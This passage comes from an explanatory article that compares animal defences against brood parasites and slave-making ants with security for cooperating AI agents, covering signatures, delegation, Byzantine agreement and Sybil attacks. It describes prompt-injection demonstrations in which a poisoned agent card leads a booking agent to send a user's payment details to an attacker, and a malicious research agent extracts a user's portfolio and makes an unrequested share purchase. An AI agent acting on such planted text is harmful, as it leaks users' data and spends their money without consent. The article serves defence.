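If the random number has 128 binary digits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An eavesdropper who had recorded a billion earlier exchanges would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of having seen the next challenge before.

Including names in the signed text stops an impostor from relaying a challenge. Suppose an impostor contacts a bank, claims to be a company's purchasing agent and receives a number to sign. It could then contact the real purchasing agent under some pretext and ask it to sign the same number. If the signed text had to name whoever asked for the signature, the real agent would name the impostor instead of the bank, and the bank would reject the answer.

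Fairy-wrens may use a simple call and response. Kleindorfer and colleagues noticed that a mother arriving with food makes a call resembling one of the other notes she sang to her eggs, and that the chicks answer with the password note. The researchers suggest that the embryos learn to link the two notes, but nobody has tested this. Even if the embryos do, the correct answer is the same at every feed, so a cuckoo that learned it once could keep using it.

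### One delegated task

Signatures become useful to a group of agents when each step of a task depends on them. Suppose a user asks an assistant agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for no more than €400, and the assistant finds a hotel agent run by another company.

The assistant downloads the hotel agent's card and checks its signature. Software first has to put the card into a standard form, because an extra space would otherwise change the hash. Cartograph does this for its own descriptions by sorting the fields and removing optional spacing. The hash excludes the signature field because the signature does not exist until the signer has finished.

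The assistant must also check whose public key it is using. An impostor can make a new pair of keys, sign a forged card with the private key and supply the matching public key, and the signature will still pass. The public key must therefore come from somewhere the impostor does not control, such as a list kept by the assistant's operator or a trusted registry.

Next comes permission. The user's payment service issues a signed token that allows the named hotel agent to charge up to €400 for one booking and expires after 30 minutes. The token also names the hotel agent's public key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without answering a challenge with the matching secret key. If the hotel agent passes the payment to a third agent, it may narrow the permission but not widen it. After *n* steps of delegation, the permission that remains is

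*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ,

meaning only what every step has allowed.

The assistant then sends a signed booking request containing the dates, the recipient's name, the time and a fresh random number. The hotel agent verifies the sender and asks the payment service for the money, and the service checks the token again before it pays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for a check like this every time an agent uses a tool, because a broad credential is issued at the start, before anyone can know what the agent will decide to do.

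Each party records the request, the permission and the result in a log. If every entry includes a hash of the one before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. The owner of a log could still rewrite all of it, so another party needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. With these records, the user can dispute a charge and find out which agent exceeded its permission.

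The A2A protocol covers only part of this chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an A2A request carries a message and whatever credentials the receiving agent requires, and that the protocol records the state of the task. The protocol leaves the legal relationship between the two organisations to other arrangements. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented systems can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep the action within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

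### Published standards and drafts in late 2026

Many of the components are established standards, but the specifications for using them with AI agents are mostly still drafts. A2A 1.0 uses JSON Web Signature, a published internet standard, to sign cards. Signing is optional, and *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that in November 2026 the specification only recommended that clients verify a signature when there is one.

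Nobody seems to have published a count of signed agent cards, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not report how many of their 310 cards were signed. We therefore cannot tell whether a client that refused unsigned cards would lose a few possible partners or nearly all of them.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Agent identity is also on the agenda of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). Agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format.

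*SoulAuth* (2026) lists drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The most developed is the architecture for WIMSE, a way for running programs to prove their identity to one another across systems. An IETF working group has adopted that draft. A separate document applying WIMSE to AI agents is an individual draft, which anyone may submit. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes further IETF proposals for an agent naming service, a registry of agent identities and a way to issue agents limited permissions.

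The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on identity for AI agents in 2025. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes the foundation's agenda as a list of gaps in applying existing login and permission standards to agents. The paper calls OIDC-A the most concrete extension of the login standard so far. OIDC-A defines standard statements about who an agent is and who delegated a task to it.

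The holder of a decentralised identifier controls its keys and does not need an account with a central provider. A verifiable credential can link the identifier to a signed claim, such as a company's statement that it operates the agent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has published standards for both, and some open-source toolkits use verifiable credentials for agents.

| Specification | Status in late 2026 | Use |
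|---|---|---|
| JSON Web Signature | Published IETF standard | Signing cards and other data |
| A2A 1.0 | Published, with signing optional | Agent cards and delegated tasks |
| OpenID Connect Core 1.0 | Final OpenID Foundation specification | Login and identity |
| Decentralised identifiers 1.0, verifiable credentials | Published W3C standards | Identifiers under the holder's control, and signed claims |
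| WIMSE architecture | IETF working-group draft, July 2026 | Identity for running programs |
| WIMSE for AI agents | Individual IETF draft, February 2026 | Applying WIMSE to agents |
| Agent naming, registry and permission schemes | IETF draft proposals | Finding agents and limiting what they may do |
| OIDC-A | Proposed extension | Agent identity and delegation chains |
| W3C community group's agent protocol | Draft | First contact between agents |

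A company can already sign its agents' messages, because the signature standards exist. The unfinished work mainly affects agents from different companies, which need to agree on where to find a key and what a permission means.

### Hostile text on a genuine card

In March 2026, *Agent Card Poisoning*, from the network-testing company Keysight, demonstrated an attack that a signature would not have stopped. Keysight simulated a host agent that books hotels through other agents. The host downloaded and stored their cards before any user made a request. One card advertised hotel bookings but also contained instructions to the host's language model.

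A user then asked for a booking and supplied a name, travel dates and payment details. The host put the request, the stored cards and a list of its own tools in a single prompt and asked the model for a plan. The model planned to send all the booking data to the attacker's address and then pass the task to the hotel agent as usual. The host carried out the first step with a general tool for sending web requests. The tool was a legitimate part of the host, so the host detected nothing invalid in the plan.

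This was one simulated scenario, and Keysight does not report how often the attack succeeds. Keysight also sells software that lets customers test their systems against it. The mechanism is still believable, because it is ordinary indirect prompt injection through text that the host has to read.

An attacker can sign a poisoned card with a valid key, because a signature does not prove that the contents can be trusted. An attacker who takes over a genuine agent's website can probably sign a false card too, if the signing key is on the same server.

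A person or a program therefore has to check the card's contents. In the tests on altered cards described earlier, GPT-5.5 caught every card with added instructions, while the small open model Mistral Nemo caught 52%. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues ran the checking model separately, without tools or memory, so that a card that fooled it could not make it send anything. Even a perfect check would miss an agent that publishes an accurate card and misbehaves later.

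### A genuine partner that turns hostile

Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated such an agent in late 2025, using an attack they call *agent session smuggling*. A2A agents can exchange many messages during a task and remember the earlier ones. In the attack, a remote agent receives a normal request and sends extra questions or instructions before it returns the expected answer.

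The researchers set up a financial assistant that delegated news research to a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked apparently harmless clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, including their investment portfolio. The exchange took up 17 activity log entries between the original request and the final answer.

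In the second demonstration, the research assistant returned the news summary but also persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the summary. As with card poisoning, these demonstrations have no success rates, and Palo Alto Networks had not seen the attack used in practice.

The attack doesn't break A2A's rules. Every message in the session comes from the agent that the financial assistant chose to contact, so a challenge-response exchange would succeed and every signature would be valid. Palo Alto Networks recommends signed cards because they prevent impersonation and help create a reliable record, but acknowledges that they don't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. The tapeworm-infected ants described earlier present the same difficulty because they are real members of the colony.

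The company considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence, provided the request appears somewhere the language model cannot influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. It also suggests comparing each message with the purpose of the original request and ending the session if the conversation strays too far. This check should catch a share purchase during a search for news. It would probably be less reliable against the clarifying questions, because a research assistant may have good reasons to ask what the user already owns.

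### Stolen keys and excessive permission

A thief with a copied signing key produces signatures that are mathematically identical to the owner's. If a key is valid for a period *T* and is stolen at a random moment in that period, the thief can use it for *T*/2 on average unless somebody cancels it. That is six months for a key that lasts a year and 15 minutes for one that lasts half an hour. Short-lived keys help less if the thief can also get into the system that renews them.

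Poor software can give a key away without a break-in. If a Schnorr signer uses the same *k* for two messages, anyone can subtract one signature from the other and calculate

*x* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂) mod *q*.

Ed25519 avoids this by calculating *k* from secret data and the message instead of relying on a random number each time. One of the IETF proposals would tie agent identities to hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without releasing the key. This makes the key much harder to copy, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use the device to sign any message.

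The damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In both demonstrations, the victim had powers that its task did not require. The financial assistant could buy shares while it was looking for news, and the booking host could send data to any web address. Limiting each agent's permissions to its task would have blocked the share purchase and the transfer of payment details to the attacker. It would not have stopped the financial assistant from revealing the user's portfolio, because the assistant disclosed it in ordinary messages that the task required.

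To defend against prompt injection, Surapani and colleagues propose that a system consider two records before each action. One shows who delegated which powers, and the other shows where the information that prompted the action came from. In the second demonstration, the delegation record might show that the user had allowed the assistant to trade, while the information record would show that the idea to buy these shares came from a research agent with no authority to order trades.

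Even narrow permissions can add up. A token that allows payments of up to €400 but does not limit their number allows €4,000 in ten payments. An agent that may read a customer file and may also send email can leak the file, though each permission is harmless alone. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems, along with enforcing permissions while an agent is working. A limit on each agent's total spending would cap the repeated payments, but an adversary who can register many validly signed agents could spend up to the limit with each one.

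## Defences that rely on the whole group

A valid signature cannot show that one adversary owns a hundred agents, or that a genuine agent has turned hostile. The other members can still limit the harm by acting together. Ant colonies do this through several layers of defence, and computer scientists have worked out how many honest members a group needs to reach a decision despite hostile ones.

### Layers of colony defence

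Members of an insect colony protect one another from disease, behaviour that biologists call *social immunity*. Termite workers, for example, produce antifungal secretions that protect the brood. Cotter, Pincheira-Donoso and Thorogood (2019) argue in *Defences against brood parasites from a social immunity perspective* that defences against brood parasites are closely related to social immunity. A bird that throws out a cuckoo's egg protects its young and the genes it shares with them, whereas an ordinary immune response helps the animal itself survive.

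Cotter and colleagues classify these defences by the stage at which the host meets the parasite. *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects* distinguishes avoidance, resistance and tolerance for fungal diseases. Together, the schemes suggest five layers of defence, each with a rough counterpart among agents.

| Layer | Animals | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Termites close off areas contaminated by a fungus | Deal only with known partners |
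| Keep out | Guards challenge strangers at the nest entrance | Require approval before an agent joins |
| Detect inside | Birds eject foreign eggs | Compare reports from several members |
| Limit the damage | Insects remove infected nestmates | Restrict permissions and isolate suspects |
| Tolerate | A large colony absorbs the loss of some workers | Reach decisions despite some hostile members |

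Many strangers at the entrance are harmless, and fighting them takes time and energy and risks injury, according to *Specific recognition of reproductive parasite workers by nest-entrance guards*, a study of bumble bees. These drawbacks count against turning away every stranger, even though that would be the safest policy.

Hosts can draw on their neighbours' experience to detect parasitism in their own nests. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* reports that reed warblers became more likely to eject a foreign egg only if they had both encountered a cuckoo themselves and noticed their neighbours reacting to one. Requiring both makes it less likely that one bird's false alarm will lead another to destroy its own egg.

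### Fight or flight against slave-makers

The slave-making ant *Temnothorax americanus*, formerly called *Protomognathus americanus*, raids related species in North America for brood that grows up to work for it. Its nests contain about five of its own workers on average, compared with about 50 in a host nest, according to *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles*. A single scout finds a host nest and goes home to fetch others, so a host colony that stops the scout may prevent the raid.

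Jongepier (2015), in *Inter- and Intraspecific Variation in the Host Defence Portfolios of Temnothorax Ants*, tested how colonies from 17 populations of two host species, about 32 colonies from each, respond to a slave-maker. Jongepier put a live slave-maker into each nest, sealed the entrance for an hour, and then counted the workers biting the intruder and those holding it by the legs or antennae. Jongepier kept observing until six hours after introducing the intruder, to see whether it escaped unharmed and whether the colony moved out.

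One host worker is too weak to hold a slave-maker, and 93% of the 329 cases of holding involved several workers. Each additional worker holding the intruder was associated with 37% lower odds of escape, but the number biting it made no detectable difference. An agent that refuses a suspicious request alone is like a lone biting ant, because the impostor can try the next agent unless the group isolates the impostor.

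Host colonies from populations with more slave-makers fought less and fled more. In Jongepier's models, ten more slave-maker colonies per hundred host colonies are associated with about 31% fewer workers holding the intruder and roughly twice the odds of evacuation. Jongepier suggests that where slave-makers are common, they have broken through the first defence, leaving flight as the next one. Slave-makers may also have become common where resistance was already weak, so the comparison cannot establish the direction of cause. The slave-makers' alarming scent can also prevent an orderly evacuation.

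Delattre, Blatrix and colleagues (2012), in *Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?*, introduced various ants into nests at two sites in France, Anduze, where the slave-maker *Myrmoxenus ravouxi* lives, and Fontainebleau, where it does not. The clearest response came from *Temnothorax nylanderi*, which the slave-maker does not use as a host. At Anduze, this species ejected 72% of slave-makers that had not already escaped, but only 26% of strangers from its own species and 24% of those from another species. Neither host species ejected slave-makers significantly more often than strangers of its own species.

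After the researchers adjusted for how closely each intruder's odour matched the colony's, the main host bit slave-makers more than it bit ants of another, non-parasitic species, but not significantly more than it bit strangers of its own species. The host may therefore recognise something specific to its parasite, and the parasite's mimicry may hide most of the effect. Delattre and colleagues also suggest that a stronger defence might not be worthwhile, because it could make workers attack more of their own nestmates.

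### Rebellion by enslaved workers

Host ants can still limit the damage after a successful raid. In *First Evidence for Slave Rebellion*, Achenbach and Foitzik (2009) reported that enslaved *Temnothorax* workers killed two thirds of the slave-makers' female pupae, tearing some apart and neglecting others.

*Geographic distribution of the anti-parasite trait "slave rebellion" and potential costs* (Pamminger, Leingärtner and colleagues, 2012) combined data from that study with new observations, for a total of 324 colonies from three US states. In West Virginia, 33% of slave-maker pupae survived in the care of enslaved workers, compared with 75% of host pupae in free nests. In Ohio, the figures were 54% and 93%. Live Science's *Slave Ants Rebel Against Oppressors* gives slightly different survival rates for slave-maker pupae, with 27% in West Virginia, 49% in New York and 58% in Ohio.

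Poor care is unlikely to explain the deaths of slave-maker pupae, because over 95% of slave-maker larvae, which need more care, survived to become pupae. Workers probably recognise the pupae by odour. Queen pupae fared worst, perhaps because they are larger and carry more odour. The strictness of West Virginia's workers may also lead them to kill some of their own colony's pupae when they live in free nests. This is not established, because the data cover only three communities and include just 15 slave-maker colonies from West Virginia.

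Enslaved workers do not reproduce, so they gain no offspring by rebelling. They may still help relatives, because a smaller slave-maker colony should raid fewer nests nearby. A gene for rebellion can spread in this way if

*rB* > *C*,

where *r* is the workers' relatedness to those they help, *B* is the benefit to these relatives' reproduction and *C* is the cost to the workers' own. Genetic tests show that enslaved workers are more closely related to host nests within raiding range than to nests farther away, so *r* could be high enough.

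The benefit to relatives may nonetheless be too small or too thinly spread to explain rebellion. Metzler, Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of space and time on the evolution of altruistic defence*, simulated the spread of a rebellion gene and found few conditions in which helping relatives could explain it. *The evolution of altruistic defense in enslaved ants* (2016) quotes Metzler as saying that such selection could work, but over larger areas and longer periods than the team had expected. Rebellion may instead be a by-product of another useful trait, such as strictness towards unfamiliar brood.

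Agents don't need relatives for this kind of defence, because their developers can have them warn other groups about a hostile coordinator even if their own group gains nothing. An agent that suspects a coordinator is hostile may be wrong, so refusing the work and reporting it would usually be safer than sabotage.

### How many traitors a group can tolerate

How a group can tolerate lying members and still make a decision is a mathematical problem. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named it the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. Generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. All the honest generals must reach the same decision, and if the general giving an order is honest, they must follow it.

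Without signatures, *n* members can guarantee this despite *f* traitors only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains that this applies when every member can message every other, messages arrive reliably and receivers know who sent them. However, a receiver cannot prove to a third member what the sender told it. Agreement also takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages.

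A group of four can tolerate one traitor. Suppose coordinator A tells agents B, C and D either "go" or "stop". Each of the three tells the other two what it heard from A, then follows the majority of the three reports it has received, one from A and two from the other agents.

- If D is the traitor and A says "go", B hears "go" from A and C, and C hears "go" from A and B. They both go, whatever D says.
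- If A is the traitor and tells B and C "go" but D "stop", the three relay these orders truthfully. Each ends up with two reports of "go" and one of "stop", so they all go.

Suppose that in a group of three, B hears "go" from A, while C tells B that A said "stop". C may be lying, in which case A is honest and B must go. But A may instead have sent different orders to B and C. B would hear the same things in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them and has to go in both. By the same reasoning, C must obey the "stop" it heard directly from A. If A is the traitor, B goes and C stops, so the honest members disagree.

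More rounds of messages would not help, because the traitor can keep its story consistent. A larger group with the same proportion of traitors would not help either. Six members, two of them traitors, can be treated as three pairs with both traitors in one pair, and each pair then acts as one member in the three-member case.

### What signatures change

Unforgeable signatures remove the ambiguity, because C can no longer invent an order from A. If A signs both "go" and "stop", B and C can exchange the two signed orders, recognise A as a traitor and fall back on an action agreed in advance, such as "stop".

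Honest members can agree on an order despite any number of traitors, *f*, if they exchange signed messages for *f* + 1 rounds. This assumes that everyone has the correct public keys, no traitor has an honest member's secret key, the membership is fixed, and honest members' messages arrive within a known time. If each member starts with its own opinion and the group must adopt any opinion that all the honest members share, the honest members must also be a majority, or the traitors could outvote them.

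| Signatures | Message delays | Decision | Members needed for *f* traitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Known limit | Order or shared opinion | 3*f* + 1 |
| Yes | Known limit | Order from one member | *f* + 2 |
| Yes | Known limit | Opinion shared by all honest members | 2*f* + 1 |
| Yes | No known limit | Order or shared opinion | 3*f* + 1 |

The last row shows that signatures don't lower the requirement if delays have no known limit. A member can wait for only *n* − *f* replies, because the *f* traitors may never answer. But the members that haven't replied may be honest and slow, so *f* of the replies it has may be lies. The other *n* − 2*f* replies outnumber the lies only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. Language-model agents on the internet can take an unpredictable time to answer, so it is safer to assume that their delays have no known limit.

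These guarantees ensure that agents agree, but not that what they agree on is true. If an honest coordinator believes a forged report, the protocol will spread the coordinator's mistaken order perfectly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also note that the threat models of this classical work don't include agents communicating in free-form language. Two agents may agree on the words of a plan and still interpret them differently.

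### One adversary with many names

All these bounds depend on counting members, so they can fail in a *Sybil attack*, in which one adversary poses as many members. John Douceur, who described the attack in 2002, showed that it is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

Suppose a group has *h* honest members and an adversary adds *s* false ones. The requirement *h* + *s* ≥ 3*s* + 1 fails once *s* reaches *h*/2, so five false agents break the guarantee for ten honest ones, and eleven would win any majority vote. Signatures do not prevent this, because the adversary can create a valid key pair for each false agent.

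The problem also arises in systems whose agents create other agents. Yang and colleagues point out that the proportion of hostile members can then change during a task, so a claim that a system tolerates, say, 30% hostile members means little without rules about who counts as a member.

A group can respond by making each identity expensive or hard to obtain.

| Method | What another identity requires | Main weakness |
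|---|---|---|
| Admission by an authority | Approval, such as proof of a registered company | The authority may make mistakes or come under attack |
| Stake | A deposit that the owner can lose | Favours wealthy attackers |
| Proof of work | Solving a computational puzzle | Uses energy and favours powerful hardware |
| Physical evidence | Another device or location | Works only where members can measure it |
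| Reputation | A record of good work | Disadvantages honest newcomers |

If every identity requires a non-refundable fee *k*, the adversary must spend about *hk*/2 to break the guarantee, while the honest members together spend *hk*, about twice as much. A deposit is better in this respect because members who behave well get it back. Expulsion must then be fair, since a successful false accusation would take an honest member's money as well as its place.

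A group can also use stake or proof of work to weight votes by the total deposit or computing power behind them, instead of counting members. An attacker then gains no extra influence by splitting these resources among a thousand names, but one with enough of them still wins the vote.

### Tokens and radio fingerprints in robot swarms

Researchers have tested two of these methods on physical robots. In 2015 Stephanie Gil, Swarun Kumar and colleagues used Wi-Fi signals to detect Sybil attacks, in which one robot pretends to be many. A Wi-Fi signal reflects off walls and other objects, so it reaches the receiver from several directions and at different strengths. This pattern depends on the transmitter's position, so all of one robot's false identities share nearly the same pattern. In tests with flying robots serving robots on the ground, the method detected over 96% of the false identities.

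The method does not need secret keys, but genuine robots very close together can have similar patterns. An adversary can also defeat it by using more transmitters in different places, although this makes each false identity more expensive. There is no comparable evidence for cloud-based agents, because thousands of honest agents may run in the same data centre.

In 2023, Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo tested a token system with robots that moved over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the proportion that was white. A robot had to spend tokens to submit an estimate. A program on a *blockchain*, a shared record that each robot kept a copy of, paid tokens to robots whose estimates were close to the group's. Robots that kept submitting bad estimates ran out of tokens and lost their influence. The researchers used up to 24 physical robots and more than 100 in simulation.

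Such a system rewards agreement with the group, which is useful only while most of the group is right. If most robots have the same faulty sensor, the accurate ones lose their tokens. The system also has to control the supply of tokens, because an adversary that receives free tokens with every new identity can keep replacing the ones it loses.

More recent work applies related ideas to language-model agents, including agents on public blockchains. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) addresses systems in which one agent at a time leads the group towards a decision. An adversary can target the leader, and several hostile leaders in a row can cause repeated failures, each wasting slow calls to a language model. In Jo's design, several agents answer at the same time and separate evaluators score the answers. The system combines the scores so as to limit the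 influence of hostile evaluators, and it chose better answers in Jo's experiments.

### Whether language-model agents can agree

The mathematical bounds show what a suitable protocol can achieve, but agents that simply discuss a question may do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to settle on one of their initial numbers between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any of them. Of 600 runs without a traitor, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%.

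Merely mentioning that traitors might exist reduced the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. The warning about impostors in the chess experiment described earlier similarly harmed honest teams.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four traitors to eight honest agents, most failures were timeouts, and the traitors rarely got the group to settle on an invalid result. The voting rule made stalling easy because two thirds of all agents had to vote to stop. With one traitor voting against, six of the eight honest agents had to vote to stop, and with three or four traitors, all eight did.

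Ordinary software can make agreement much more reliable. Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model and added hostile agents that pushed for high or low numbers. In theory, a group with 15 honest members can tolerate up to seven hostile ones, but agreement often failed with fewer. The researchers then removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers before each agent saw the list. For example, with *f* = 1, the list 3, 20, 21, 22, 48 becomes 20, 21, 22. If there are at most *f* hostile agents, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest ones.

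The filter raised agreement to about 100%. It also worked when the researchers set *f* to 6 but included only zero, two or four traitors. Without the filter, those groups agreed in six, three and two out of ten runs, respectively. However, these attacks were easy for it to stop because the traitors tended to propose extreme numbers and had no information about the filter. A traitor that proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it. The filter also works only on values that software can put in order, so it could not directly filter travel plans or code.

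*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of seven agents solving school maths problems could often cope with more traitors than the one-third limit allows, in some cases six. This seems to contradict the limit, but an agent can check a maths answer for itself and ignore the others, whereas B in the three-member example had no way to check what A had told C. With six traitors, only one honest agent is left, so its success shows that it resisted pressure, not that a group reached agreement.

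Real tasks often lack a rule for proceeding without everyone's consent. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent try to arrange a meeting with several teaching assistants' agents. With three assistants in a group conversation, honest agents succeeded in nine of ten runs. When one assistant's agent kept making excuses, the group booked a meeting in none of the runs with GPT-5.4, and in 30% when Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor.

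Nobody had told the agents how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. A rule such as "book the time if two of the three assistants can come" would have stopped the staller from blocking the meeting. Chugh and colleagues propose shared software that verifies identities, delivers messages in order, enforces rules for each kind of task and keeps evidence for later investigation. It would supplement each agent's own software, as the layers of colony defence supplement one another.

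### Reputation and quarantine

A group can also give some members more weight than others. Stated confidence is a poor basis for this, because a hostile agent can claim any level of confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier approach for assuming that hostile agents report their reliability honestly. It instead combines an established consensus method with a network designed to limit each hostile agent's influence. In its tests, honest agents maintained their performance where earlier approaches collapsed.

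Reputation for past work is harder to fake than confidence, but an attacker can earn it. If a new agent needs 100 successful jobs before the group trusts it with payments, the attacker can do 100 honest jobs, possibly for pay, and steal on the next. Reputation therefore works better if the group limits what any agent can do in one step, however good its record. The group should also prevent agents with bad records from returning under new names, which again requires making new identities hard to obtain.

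Quarantine limits how far a compromised agent's influence can spread. Ants do something similar with disease. In 2018 Nathalie Stroeymeyt and colleagues reported that garden ant colonies changed their pattern of contacts after some foragers had encountered a fungus, which reduced its transmission. For agents, suppose that each compromised member misleads *β* others per hour and the group isolates it after *τ* hours. It misleads *βτ* others on average, and the spread dies out if

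*βτ* < 1.

If an impostor agent messages 20 others an hour and one in ten believes it, it misleads one agent every half hour on average, so the group has half an hour to isolate it before the first is likely to be misled. Requiring evidence for every claim might reduce the believers to one in 40, which would give the group two hours. Checking individual messages therefore gives the group more time to investigate a suspect before isolating it, which reduces the risk of quarantining a genuine member. This calculation assumes that the false claim spreads only through messages. A copy in shared memory could keep misleading agents after the quarantine began.

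### When copies fail together

Votes, like the accusations discussed earlier, are weaker evidence when they come from copies of one model. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent votes among *n* members as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents provide about as much evidence as two.

Agents can also become less independent during a task. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a team investigating a security incident in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*. One agent misreads a pattern in the logs, and others repeat its summary until it looks like a consensus. Having each agent inspect the logs and record its own answer before reading the other answers would prevent this copying, but not an error that all the agents make for the same reason.

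Correlated failure matters for Byzantine agreement too, because a deceived agent can do as much harm as a hostile one. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty members. If four of the ten run on the same model, one message that deceives that model can push the number of faulty members past the limit. More generally, no model should run more than *f* of the group's 3*f* + 1 members, so the group needs at least four different models. Even four may be too few if the models learned from similar data or all rely on the same poisoned document.

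Ant colonies have little of this diversity because their members learn a common odour. Jongepier found that *Temnothorax longispinosus* odours varied more where slave-makers were present, but only between colonies. This variation makes it harder for a parasite to match many colonies with one odour, but the members of any one colony remain open to the same deception. The operator of a group of agents can mix models within the group. The gap between the two Qwen3 models in the agreement tests suggests that adding weaker models has a drawback, because a model that fails often uses up part of the group's tolerance even when nobody attacks it.

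## How attack and defence change each other over time

Colonies of the ant *Temnothorax longispinosus* vary more in odour near slave-making ants, possibly in response to these parasites. New odours favour slave-makers that can match them, which in turn favours colonies whose odours change again. Biologists call this mutual adjustment *coevolution*. Attackers of AI agents adapt similarly when they study a defence and rewrite their attacks to get past it.

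### Which side adapts faster

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage can favour a counter-adaptation in another, escalating into an "arms race". They argued that the lineage under stronger selection may evolve faster. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, whereas a fox that loses one misses a meal and may still breed. Rabbits should therefore improve at escaping faster than foxes improve at catching them. Dawkins and Krebs called this the "life-dinner principle".

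Dawkins proposed an opposing idea in 1982, the "rare-enemy principle". If foxes are scarce, most rabbits never have to outrun one, so slow rabbits do nearly as well as fast ones. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model. They found that selection is stronger on the prey only if

*k* < (*ap*)² · (*N*_pred / *N*_prey) · (*μ*_pred / *μ*_prey),

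where *k* is how easily failed hunts starve a predator, *a* is the rate at which each predator attacks, *p* is the share of attacks that succeed, *N* is the size of each population and *μ* is its death rate from other causes. Suppose that *a* is 1, half of all attacks succeed and the two death rates are equal. If *k* is 0.05, selection is stronger on the prey when there are fewer than five of them per predator, and stronger on the predators when there are more.

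Brood parasites may benefit both from having more to lose than their hosts and from often being outnumbered by them. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that losing usually kills a parasite but only reduces its host's reproduction. The life-dinner principle therefore favours the parasite over its host, just as it favours a rabbit over the predator hunting it.

McLean and colleagues also found that selection on both sides is strongest when they are evenly matched. If predators nearly always win, a slightly faster rabbit still gets caught, so it hardly benefits from the extra speed. For the same reason, a host whose defences are far behind its parasite's attacks may stay behind.

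### A cycle with two host types

An arms race need not push a trait ever further in one direction. Suppose that hosts come in two types, A and B, and that each parasite mimics one of them. Let *h* be the share of hosts that are type A and *q* the share of parasites that mimic A. Their rates of change are

*h*′ = *s* · *h*(1 − *h*)(1 − 2*q*)

*q*′ = *b* · *q*(1 − *q*)(2*h* − 1),

where *s* and *b* are the strength of selection on hosts and parasites. Type A hosts become more common when fewer than half of the parasites mimic them, and mimics of A become more common when more than half of the hosts are type A. Song, Gokhale and colleagues (2015), in *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size*, compare this case to the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

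The table follows one cycle with *s* equal to *b*.

| Type A hosts | Mimics of A | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | Mimics of A spread, and type A begins to decline |
| 50% | 90% | Type A keeps declining, and its mimics begin to decline too |
| 10% | 50% | Mimics of A keep declining, and type A begins to recover |
| 50% | 10% | Type A keeps spreading, and its mimics begin to recover |

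The shares then return to 90% and 50%, and the cycle repeats. It neither shrinks nor grows, because the quantity

[*h*(1 − *h*)]ᵇ · [*q*(1 − *q*)]ˢ

stays constant.

Rare host types gain an advantage because parasites that mimic them find few hosts to exploit and die out. This advantage appears only once the mimics have become rare too. Between the second and third rows of the table, type A is already in the minority but still declining, because its mimics remain common.

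Small cycles around the midpoint last about 4π/√(*sb*) generations, or 126 if *s* and *b* are both 0.1. Parasites that respond a hundred times faster make the cycle only ten times shorter, because the hosts still change slowly. Song and colleagues found that the pattern becomes more complicated if population sizes vary and one parasite can exploit both host types. A parasite that can exploit every host type also weakens the advantage of being rare.

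Real populations contain matching types. *Coevolution in Action* describes a host of the common cuckoo with three distinct egg colours, and cuckoos that lay eggs in the same three. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained*, used a related model to examine how several egg types persist in another host, the rufescent prinia, and in its cuckoo.

### Half a century of cuckoo finch eggs

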